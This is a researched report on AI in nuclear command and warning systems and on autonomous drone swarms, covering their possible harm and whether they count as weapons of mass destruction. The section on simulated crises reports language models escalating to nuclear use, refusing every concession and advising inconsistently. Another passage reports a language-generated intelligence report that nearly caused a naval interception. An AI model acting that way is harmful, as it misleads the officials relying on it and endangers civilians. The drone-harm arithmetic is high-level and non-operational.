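On 26 September 1983, the partly automated Soviet satellite system Oko signalled that five American intercontinental missiles were approaching. The signal passed the prescribed checks, as bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* recounts, and regulations required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report it. He judged that it was probably a false alarm, because he doubted that the Americans would attack with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). The cause turned out to be sunlight on clouds, and his superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

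Petrov used knowledge that was not in the satellite data. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while most false alarms looked like this one, the chance that the alarm was real would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. He kept a false alarm from reaching people who would have had even less time to check it. Chatham House credits him with saving the world from nuclear escalation, which is probably an overstatement, since his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch.

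An officer with a modern AI system might find it harder to do the same. Su and colleagues describe "automation bias", the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output uncritically and, over time, to mistake its suggestions for their own judgement. A more reliable system could make this worse. Petrov distrusted Oko partly because it was new, whereas someone who has seen a system get ten thousand readings right has good reason to trust the next one. Human operators also failed to prevent American Patriot air-defence batteries from shooting down several friendly aircraft in 2003.

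People are more likely to defer to AI when they have less time to decide. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Miscalculation*, the United States and Russia keep land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes of a decision. This lets them "launch on warning", which means firing before the incoming warheads land, based on sensor evidence alone. A retired Chinese missile-force officer said in 2020 that China could also retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and these launch policies by late 2025, though several nuclear-armed states had explored using AI for early warning.

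Neighbouring countries have even less time. In May 2025, during a brief conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can reason as Petrov did in that time, so Pakistan has a strong incentive to let software make the assessment. The strike was conventional, which supports SIPRI's (2025) warning that military AI with no nuclear role can still push leaders towards faster reactions and mistakes.

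### Automated launch

A state could go further and let a machine order the launch. The usual argument for this is that an enemy might otherwise hope to escape retaliation by killing the state's leaders first. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders after such an attack, but it kept a small crew of officers involved.

Automation could also make threats more persuasive. Opponents may not believe a leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal. If the launch no longer depends on the leader, opponents cannot count on a last-minute change of mind. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. They found in earlier experiments that automated threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

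But the same arrangement removes the person who might recognise a false alarm. In the example above, a machine that launched on every alarm from one sensor would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Requiring two independent sensors to agree would cut mistaken launches to about one in 100, which is still far too high when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

Governments seem to understand this. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain automated retaliation. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates and other experts used the Rome Declaration of July 2026 to ask for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into launch systems. Fully automated launch is probably the least likely of the four dangers for now, but a state that came to fear losing its leaders and missiles in the first few minutes of a war might consider it.

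### False information

False information can enter nuclear decision-making at several points. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data can skew its output, and users may not notice because they cannot see how the model works. A cyberattack on sensors or communications could directly create a false picture of events. Fake videos and documents can mislead an analyst, or the public, without anyone breaking into a system.

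The most serious case reported so far arose from a mistake within the US military rather than an enemy's actions. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

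Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. Many things would have had to go wrong between boarding a ship and a nuclear exchange, and the account depends on CNN's unnamed sources. But the report travelled a long way before anyone caught the error, even though AI had no authority over weapons. If the interception had gone ahead and China had responded, both countries would have been in the kind of crisis in which a false alarm looks convincing.

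AI-generated fakes can also do damage by making leaders doubt real information. After American strikes on Iran in early 2026, fake videos showed attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and one social media user claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it. GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* reports that US Central Command denied the attacks. A military can easily check on its own ship, but it may not be able to check a rival's claim about an explosion at a missile base. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads the same Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Leaders who stop trusting this information could dismiss a true message that an alarm was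 a mistake.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. States protect that ability by hiding weapons, mainly on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could make these weapons easier to find by combining satellite images, radar and underwater sound to detect patterns that human analysts would miss. In a crisis, a state that thinks its weapons are no longer hidden may feel pressure to use them before losing them.

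Su and colleagues show that several sides share this worry. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI, quantum technology and better sensors could threaten American missile submarines. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia increasingly feared that their mobile launchers could be tracked. The Livermore report argued for a new truck-mounted missile, which was a reason to stress the danger to submarines. Neither document shows that anyone can yet track a country's whole force of submarines or mobile launchers.

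Destroying an entire force would require near-perfect information. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others, it would have only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 50 launchers in a fairly large force (0.95⁵⁰). Against ten launchers, the chance would be about 60 per cent. States with small arsenals therefore have the most to fear from better detection, although only a very confident or very desperate attacker would accept even a 60 per cent chance of success.

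The fear can be dangerous even if detection never becomes that good. A state can't know exactly what its rivals can find, so it may plan for the worst by building more missiles, moving them more often or preparing to launch on warning. Preparing to launch on warning would make the state more dependent on its early-warning system, including any AI in it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models chose from 27 possible actions over a simulated two-week crisis. All were prone to sudden escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

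In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games over 329 turns as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

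At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the opponent's homeland, in 76 per cent. Each model played 14 sides, counting its game against itself as two.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
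| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a test without time pressure would have made it look much safer.

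The rules probably explain part of this. The side that chose the more extreme action on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A player trying to win had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede, and its mistakes had no real-world consequences. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and 21 games are too few for precise percentages.

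In a much larger test with different results, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. For every model, less than 2 per cent of answers recommended using them.

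GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap between 95 per cent and less than 2 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of games and the second is a share of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players, and if each carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules and from playing against an opponent that also escalates. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves.

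For anyone considering such a model as an adviser, the benchmark's most useful finding is that the models' answers were inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers were nuclear when the model was advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine and is not necessarily bias.

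Neither study tested humans on the same task, and the benchmark's multiple-choice format left out private diplomacy and requests for more information. In a separate US–China wargame without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. None of these experiments gives the probability that AI will cause a nuclear war, because no government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and a military system would have its own instructions, data and users. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The experiments show that a model's advice in a crisis can change with a deadline or from one try to the next, which officials should know before they rely on it.

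### Whether AI could lower the risk

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. The strongest argument for using AI there is that human-run systems already produce false alarms. A model that compared each signal with every known rocket launch, sensor fault and trick of the light might cut false alarms tenfold, from 53 a year to about five in the example above. Faster analysis could also give leaders a few more minutes to think.

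War on the Rocks proposes something close to an automated Petrov, an algorithm that could give leaders compelling evidence that an alert was false, and so a reason for restraint. The idea is attractive because leaders in a crisis are mostly under pressure to act. An officer who doubts an alarm would have evidence to show a superior, not just intuition.

The main objection is that states may not use the extra time to think. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants AI to give leaders more time for better decisions, but warns that states may rush to automate and end up with less time to decide. If one side can detect and respond faster, its rival has a reason to speed up as well. Leaders may also distrust a system that reports no attack, since they could lose their ability to retaliate if it is wrong. Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing a real attack can drive states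 to automate more.

AI warning systems are also hard to test. Engineers can measure the rate of false alarms in peacetime because they have plenty of readings. About 30,000 readings in a row without a false alarm would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, provided the readings were independent. But in a crisis, rivals move missiles, jam sensors and behave in other ways that are rare in the peacetime data, so the measured rate may no longer hold. Engineers can use only simulations and missile tests to estimate how well a system would detect a real nuclear attack.

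An AI system that could flag an alarm as doubtful but never confirm one would avoid some of these difficulties. If it wrongly flagged a real alarm, the state would respond late or miss the chance to launch early, but the error wouldn't start a nuclear war. A state whose submarines are safe can accept that risk because it can still retaliate after an attack, but a state that expects to lose most of its missiles in the first strike may be unwilling to.

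## How drone swarms work and how much harm they could do

Drone swarms mainly affect the delivery of weapons. The harm a swarm armed with ordinary explosives could do depends mostly on how many drones an attacker can launch, how well they work without pilots and how many get past the defences.

Many people first encountered the idea of drone swarms as weapons in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny armed drones use facial recognition to hunt people. It was released by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on technological risks, and Kallenborn reports that it had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Its creator, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that autonomous weapons are bound to become WMD because an attacker can launch any number of them. Whether they would count as WMD is separate from how well they would work, and the drones now used in wars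 are much less capable than those in the film.

### How a swarm holds together

In a drone swarm searching a forest for a lost hiker, for example, each drone uses its sensors to track its own position and what lies below, and sends some of this information to the others by radio. Onboard software uses these reports to assign each drone an area of the forest. If a drone crashes, its messages stop, and the others split its area between them without a new order from the ground.

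The rules for movement can be simple. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds flock realistically if each one keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays close to the group. His flocks had no leader and no overall plan. Drone programmers use similar rules to keep a formation together when it loses members.

Some drones in a swarm can carry sensors, others weapons or radio relays, and some may serve only as decoys. Kallenborn expects such mixed swarms to cost more as they become more sophisticated, which would reduce their appeal.

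Serhii Kupriienko, who founded the Ukrainian-American company Swarmer, considers communication the main limit on a swarm's size. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports his strict definition of a swarm, in which every drone has information about all the others and can make decisions without a leader. With n drones, each round of updates then involves n × (n − 1) pieces of information, which is 6 for three drones, 600 for twenty-five and 9,900 for a hundred. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), Swarmer's own drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

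Designers can reduce communication traffic by having each drone exchange data with only a few neighbours, but information then takes longer to spread through the swarm. They can also route all data through a central hub. Kallenborn points out that a hub would limit the swarm's range, slow its responses and give a defender a single valuable target.

### Why operators become the bottleneck

Without swarm software, each drone needs its own pilot, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. If better software reduced the work to ten seconds of attention per drone per minute, one person could manage six drones, and a hundred would take 17 people. If each drone needed ten seconds every ten minutes, one person could manage 60.

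That assumes the demands arrive evenly, which they don't in an attack. If a hundred drones reach an area together, one person who needs 15 seconds to check each target would take 25 minutes, longer than a small armed drone can usually fly. A commander could send fewer drones, bring in a dozen more operators, approve targets in batches or let the software choose. Letting the software choose saves the most labour but gives up the most human control. This is why Kallenborn thinks a truly massive swarm would probably need autonomy in both movement and targeting.

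Engineers have automated movement much faster than sceptics expected. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, puts the number one person can control today at about 100. In Ukraine, Swarmer's software has cut the crew for one kind of operation from nine people to three, according to dev.ua.

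People still mostly choose the targets. Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, told the news agency AFP that nobody can yet trust the technology to decide what is a valid target, according to Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*. Human checks add little delay with today's small groups, since a person could check eight targets in two minutes at the pace assumed above. They will be harder to keep when armies want to send a hundred drones, because checking a hundred targets at that pace would take one person 25 minutes.

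### The record so far

Journalists and officials call almost any large group of drones a swarm, which makes the record look longer than it is.

| Event | Drones | Did they coordinate with one another? | Who chose the targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US test, 2016 | 103 | Yes | Nobody (unarmed) |
| Attack on Russian bases in Syria, 2018 | 13 | No sign of it | People, beforehand |
| Israeli operations in Gaza, 2021 | Not published | Reportedly | Unclear |
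| Ukrainian missions with Swarmer's software, from 2024 | Usually 3, up to 8 | Yes | People |
| Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | 10 | Reportedly | The drones, according to one developer |
| Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | 117 | No | People |
| Russian V2U attacks, 2025 | 6 or 7 | Possibly | Probably the drones |

In the American test, fighter jets released small Perdix drones that adjusted to one another in flight. The Pentagon announced the test in January 2017, which Kallenborn mistakenly gives as the date of the test itself. The test showed that a hundred drones could fly as a group on a range where nobody was jamming or shooting at them.

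In the 2018 attack in Syria, an armed group sent homemade drones to preset coordinates at an air base and a naval base. Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down seven and took control of the other six. By that account, the thirteen drones did no damage, though the ministry had reason to play down the attack.

Press reports described Israel's use of small drones against Hamas in May 2021 as the first drone swarm in combat. The Israeli military has published little about how much the drones coordinated with each other and how much their operators controlled them, so outsiders can't tell whether the drones were a swarm.

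Most of the recent evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Russia often sends hundreds of long-range Shahed drones in one night, but they generally follow assigned routes, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) finds no public evidence that they divide targets among themselves or reorganise after losses. In Operation Spiderweb, planners rather than the drones themselves coordinated the attack. Ukraine spent 18 months preparing it, hid 117 drones deep inside Russia and used them against bomber bases.

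Swarmer's system comes closer to a real swarm. An operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide up the work and adjust to losses. Ukrainian forces first used it to lay mines and later for strikes, and they have tested it with groups of 25. The company counts more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many involved several drones working together. The head of Ukraine's military AI centre told AFP that swarms were still "in the testing phase", and RUSI found no use on a meaningful scale. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose competing company The Fourth Law sells software for individual drones, calls swarms "totally overhyped", and the evidence so far supports him.

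### Autonomous targeting, confirmed and claimed

The best-documented kind of autonomy begins after a person has chosen the target. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes software that locks on to the target and flies the drone for the last few hundred metres. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), one operator at a 2026 demonstration in Maryland assigned five drones to points on an old British tank. The drones, carrying chalk instead of explosives, flew the final 200 metres by themselves. The cheap Russian Molniya has similar guidance as standard, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025.

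Software can also choose a target within limits a person has set. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone did this in 2026 using a map a human had drawn.

Evidence that drones have searched for and chosen their own targets in combat is thinner. The strongest evidence concerns the Russian V2U. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian specialists who examined V2Us intercepted in October and November 2025 found a computer that could recognise objects but no modem or other means of outside communication, so nobody could have been steering those drones in flight. A person might still have chosen an area or a type of target before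 launch, so the missing modem alone doesn't prove that the drones chose their own targets.

Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked together. The V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. The evidence for swarming is even weaker. Six or seven V2Us have flown in formation with distinctive wing markings, which the drones might use to recognise one another through their cameras, but Bondar says this is an inference.

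Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human input. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine has not confirmed this and says it would be the first publicly reported case. But a UN panel had already reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, though it did not establish that they had killed anyone while operating autonomously. Such claims will remain hard to check because drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

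Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt promoted swarms from 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that it had fielded any, and her Ukrainian military contacts had seen none. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Even so, in October 2026 *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

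### The arithmetic of scale

A simple product gives a first estimate of the harm from an attack:

harm = drones launched × share that arrive × casualties per arrival

Suppose an attacker launches 1,000 drones. Jamming stops 60 per cent of them, and guns, nets and interceptors stop half of the remaining 400, so 200 arrive. If each of those causes half a casualty on average, there are 100 casualties. These numbers are invented, but an arrival rate of 20 per cent is roughly in line with one estimate that 75 per cent of some types of drone made today never reach their targets.

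| Case | Launched | Arrive | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 |
| Jamming no longer works | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 250 |
| Jamming no longer works, but the physical defences stop 90% | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50 |
| Ten times as many drones, same shares | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 1,000 |
| Ten times as many drones, but the physical defences can stop only 200 | 10,000 | 3,800 (38%) | 1,900 |

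Defences reduce the share of drones that arrive, and they matter as much as the number launched. They can also run out. In the last row, the attacker launches ten times as many drones and causes 19 times the harm, because the defenders run out of defences after the first 200 drones. Similarly, RUSI says a few dozen drones could exhaust the automatic protection on armoured vehicles.

Larger attacks are not always more efficient, though. RUSI also cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones have been less effective per drone than smaller ones, apparently for lack of good planning software. Casualties per drone that gets through would probably also fall in larger attacks, as people took shelter and several drones attacked the same target.

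A drone swarm would have to be enormous to kill as many people as a nuclear weapon. At the rates in the starting example, killing 70,000 people, a low estimate of the deaths at Hiroshima, would take 700,000 drones. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of small drones a year, but nobody has come close to launching 700,000 at once, and an armed group could not build that many. An attack with a few thousand could still kill hundreds of people, more than most terrorist attacks do.

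AI can raise the middle term, the hit rate, for the attacker. In Ukraine, autonomous navigation has raised the hit rate of small piloted drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to CSIS figures in The Decoder. That would multiply the harm by 3.5 to 8. The Fourth Law, which sells a guidance module, says the module makes a hit four times as likely, Defense One (2026) reports. This figure comes from the seller, but it falls within the same range.

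### What defences can do

Autonomy helps drones largely by defeating jammers, which have been the most important defence in Ukraine. A jammer cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and an autonomous drone doesn't need that link. It may still need satellite navigation to reach the area, and defenders can jam or falsify that signal.

Physical defences work whether or not a drone has a pilot. Arab News' *From AI to Starlink* describes how Ukrainians have put nets over roads and cages on trucks, and built cheap interceptor drones, with machine guns as a last resort. In November 2026, *Ukrainian Blysk Laser System Shoots Down Geran Jet-Powered Drone* (Safronov, 2026) reported the first such shootdown by a Ukrainian laser. A laser needs no ammunition but has to hit its targets one at a time, so a large group of drones could still overwhelm it.

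Electromagnetic weapons are more promising against large numbers, because one pulse can disable every drone in its path. The Turkish company ASELSAN stopped 51 drones at once in a test, according to Militarnyi's *Turkey’s ASELSAN Neutralizes 51 Drones Simultaneously With EJDERHA Electromagnetic System* (2026). But manufacturers test their weapons under favourable conditions, and each weapon protects only a small area. Most of these defences suit a base or a stretch of road much better than a city.

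### Drones as carriers of other weapons

Drones carrying chemical or biological agents are a long-standing concern because each one that reached its target might cause more casualties. None of the operations described above involved such agents, and anyone who had made one would be dangerous even without a swarm.

### Is indiscriminate killing easier?

Russian and Ukrainian engineers have struggled to make drones autonomous because on the battlefield the software has to tell enemies from friends, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued in July that an attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately has to solve almost none of these problems. Drones can already find their way through buildings and follow people. He thinks the remaining step is to combine these abilities in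 a small, cheap machine, which he expects to be possible within years if it isn't already.

He also claims that governments will struggle to control the parts, because they are ordinary consumer electronics, and that defences cannot cover a city. He imagines a large attack that leaves the survivors trapped indoors, afraid to go out for food or help. He thinks that the weapon would appeal most to rogue states that want a deterrent without nuclear weapons, and that terrorists might eventually buy or smuggle it.

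The central step in this argument seems right. Kronshtadt's failure and Swarmer's small groups show that drones are hard to coordinate, but an indiscriminate attack might not need coordination. A thousand drones that each worked alone would still be drones en masse, with no network to overload or jam. They would waste effort by attacking the same places, but an attacker who didn't care whom they killed might accept that.

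Nobody has carried out such an attack. This is some evidence against the more urgent forecasts, since armed groups have had cheap drones for about a decade, and Islamic State was using them against soldiers in Iraq by 2016. But those drones had pilots or preset routes, so their record is weak evidence about autonomous ones. The nearest precedent is the Russian drone attacks around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. A UN commission found in 2025 that the drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians, killing nearly 150 people over many months. Residents became afraid to go outside, much as Choussat imagines, although the attackers needed pilots and a nearby front line.

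Terrorists also have guns, vehicles and homemade bombs, which need no software, and most groups choose what they know will work. But drones let attackers stay at a distance and survive to try again. That probably makes them more attractive for assassinations and small attacks than for an assault on a city, which would take thousands of working machines.

Choussat is least convincing when he treats integration as a minor step. Each component may exist, but an attacker has to make them work together reliably. That takes repeated testing, and flying armed prototypes attracts attention. A state at war developed the V2U and could test successive versions in combat. Spiderweb shows that a determined organisation can smuggle drones past a large security service, but a national intelligence agency needed a year and a half to place 117 of them, with people choosing the targets. A terrorist group would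 have to hide a project several times larger. Small drones also have a short range, so an attacker has to bring them close to the target, which gives police and border guards a chance to find them.

A state would face fewer of these obstacles. Russia has obtained the electronics despite sanctions. Bondar counts 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from American companies. It is less clear whether a swarm would make a good deterrent. Choussat argues that it could threaten a city while sparing its neighbours, unlike a biological weapon. Kallenborn agrees that swarms could kill large numbers of unprotected people, but thinks they would deter poorly because an opponent has so many possible defences against them. A government that relied on a swarm could not be sure what share of its drones would arrive, and its enemy could keep reducing that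 share.

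## Whether autonomous swarms count as weapons of mass destruction

Artillery killed far more people in the First World War than poison gas did, yet only gas is classed as a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). The amount of harm a swarm could do therefore can't alone determine how to classify it. In his 2020 study, Kallenborn put aside the competing definitions and asked why governments have separate treaties, policies and agencies for WMD. He found three reasons: WMD can do much more harm than other weapons, their users cannot reliably spare civilians, and they kill by unusual means such as disease, poison or radiation.

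He then applied these reasons to two kinds of armed swarm. In one, people choose the targets. The other, which he calls an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm, moves and chooses targets by itself.

| Reason for setting WMD apart | People choose the targets | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm | Yes | Yes |
| Inability to spare civilians | No | Yes, for now |
| Unusual way of killing | No | No |

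Kallenborn concludes that fully autonomous drone swarms are WMDs but other swarms are not. He never says how many of the criteria for a WMD a weapon must meet, and by his own account radiological weapons, which are on most official lists, do not easily cause mass casualties. His conclusion assumes that a weapon is a WMD if it can cause great harm and cannot spare civilians.

Swarms fail the third test because drones kill with bullets and explosives, and the danger mostly ends when the attack does, whereas a disease can spread and fallout can linger. This weakens his case only slightly, because nuclear weapons also kill largely by blast and heat, and the UN's 1948 definition is based only on destructive effect.

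Landmines are a harder case for Kallenborn. They can't tell a soldier from a child, and armies have laid many millions of them, but few people would call them WMD. Kallenborn might answer that mines stay in place. He argues that an automated gun turret on Antarctic sea ice threatens almost nobody unless it can move. Yet mines have killed civilians for decades without moving, because people walk into minefields.

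### Why a million rifles would not count

Kallenborn argues that a swarm has no natural upper limit on its size, so the harm it could do can pass any threshold. In a 2021 article, he calculated that 39,000 armed drones could match a low estimate of the deaths at Nagasaki. That assumes an average of one death per drone, ten times the rate in the earlier hypothetical example. To show how easily numbers grow, his article for the Modern War Institute cites Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But those were display drones, and he concedes in his study that the ones flown at the Olympics were not a true swarm.

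Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, answered the objection that rifles and artillery should also qualify as weapons of mass destruction if large numbers are all it takes. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them and something like a whole country supports the soldiers. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. On this view, a weapon is scalable if its harm can grow without the number of attackers growing. Russell told Crowder (2017) that Google is scalable in the same way, since it can serve a billion customers without a billion employees.

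American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, more than the low estimates for Hiroshima or Nagasaki. That raid took roughly 300 aircraft and a few thousand airmen, while one bomber with a crew of twelve dropped the Hiroshima bomb. Russell's criterion distinguishes the two attacks, as ordinary usage does, but a criterion based only on deaths would not.

Russell goes too far when he says such weapons need no support personnel. Someone has to build, charge, transport and launch them, as the long preparation for Operation Spiderweb showed. This need for personnel limits who could assemble a swarm, but it doesn't disqualify swarms as weapons of mass destruction, since nuclear weapons also take thousands of people to build and only a few to use.

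A 2020 post from the Future of Life Institute, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, defines a WMD as a weapon with which one person can directly kill many others with very little support. It estimates that if tiny armed drones cost $100 each, half of them succeeded and delivery doubled the price, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. If only one in ten succeeded, the total would be $200 million, which many states could still afford. One reader commented that most people in a city are indoors at any given time, and that hundreds of thousands of killing machines would be a major industrial order.

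More recent versions of the claim use even larger numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists drone swarms alongside engineered diseases and huge nuclear arsenals, and calculates that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. The arithmetic is sound, since eight billion drones of 16 cubic centimetres each take up about 128,000 cubic metres. But the calculation covers only storage, and nobody has shown that a drone that small could find and kill a person at a useful distance.

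### The film as an argument

Russell made *Slaughterbots* because he thought officials had misunderstood the danger. He told Crowder that a senior US defence official had assured him autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. *Slaughterbots* instead shows people using the weapons. A company boss demonstrates a palm-sized drone, and unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of Congress and students. Russell presented it at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2017. According to Russell (2022), the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

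Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four of the film's other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce such drones as WMD, that no defence works, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. He wrote that chicken wire could stop the drones in the film.

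Russell and three colleagues replied that a few people could launch essentially unlimited numbers of drones, which they called "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" (quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, 2018). Autonomy does let a few people launch many drones, because it removes the need for pilots, but it doesn't follow that anyone can build the drones or that they will get past the defences. Russell told Crowder he knew of no effective countermeasures, while Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, though that count doesn't show how well they work.

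The two sides were partly talking about different attackers. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected armed groups to launch larger and more autonomous drone attacks, but not on a scale that would justify the WMD label. Russell was thinking mainly of scale, and agreed that small numbers of drones change little. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, he expected a few homemade autonomous drones to raise the casualties in an attack from tens to hundreds, and saw the real threat in swarms that could cause tens of thousands. He had guessed in 2017 that a wartime crash programme could produce the weapon shown in the film *Slaughterbots* in under two years. Nine years later no state is known to have fielded it, so either it is harder to build or less useful than he thought, or nobody has made that kind of effort.

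### Could a swarm spare civilians?

Kallenborn's second reason depends on how well machines recognise targets. A swarm would have to tell a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow. Even if it could, the person with the rifle might be a farmer, or a soldier too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Kallenborn wrote in 2020 that people on both sides of the debate did not expect machines to make these distinctions soon.

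The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually do it better than soldiers. Kallenborn lists six of his reasons:

- A robot is expendable, so it can wait longer before firing.
- Its sensors may be better than human senses.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement.
- It is less prone to see what it expects to see.
- It can combine more information, faster.
- In a mixed team, it could report abuses by human soldiers.

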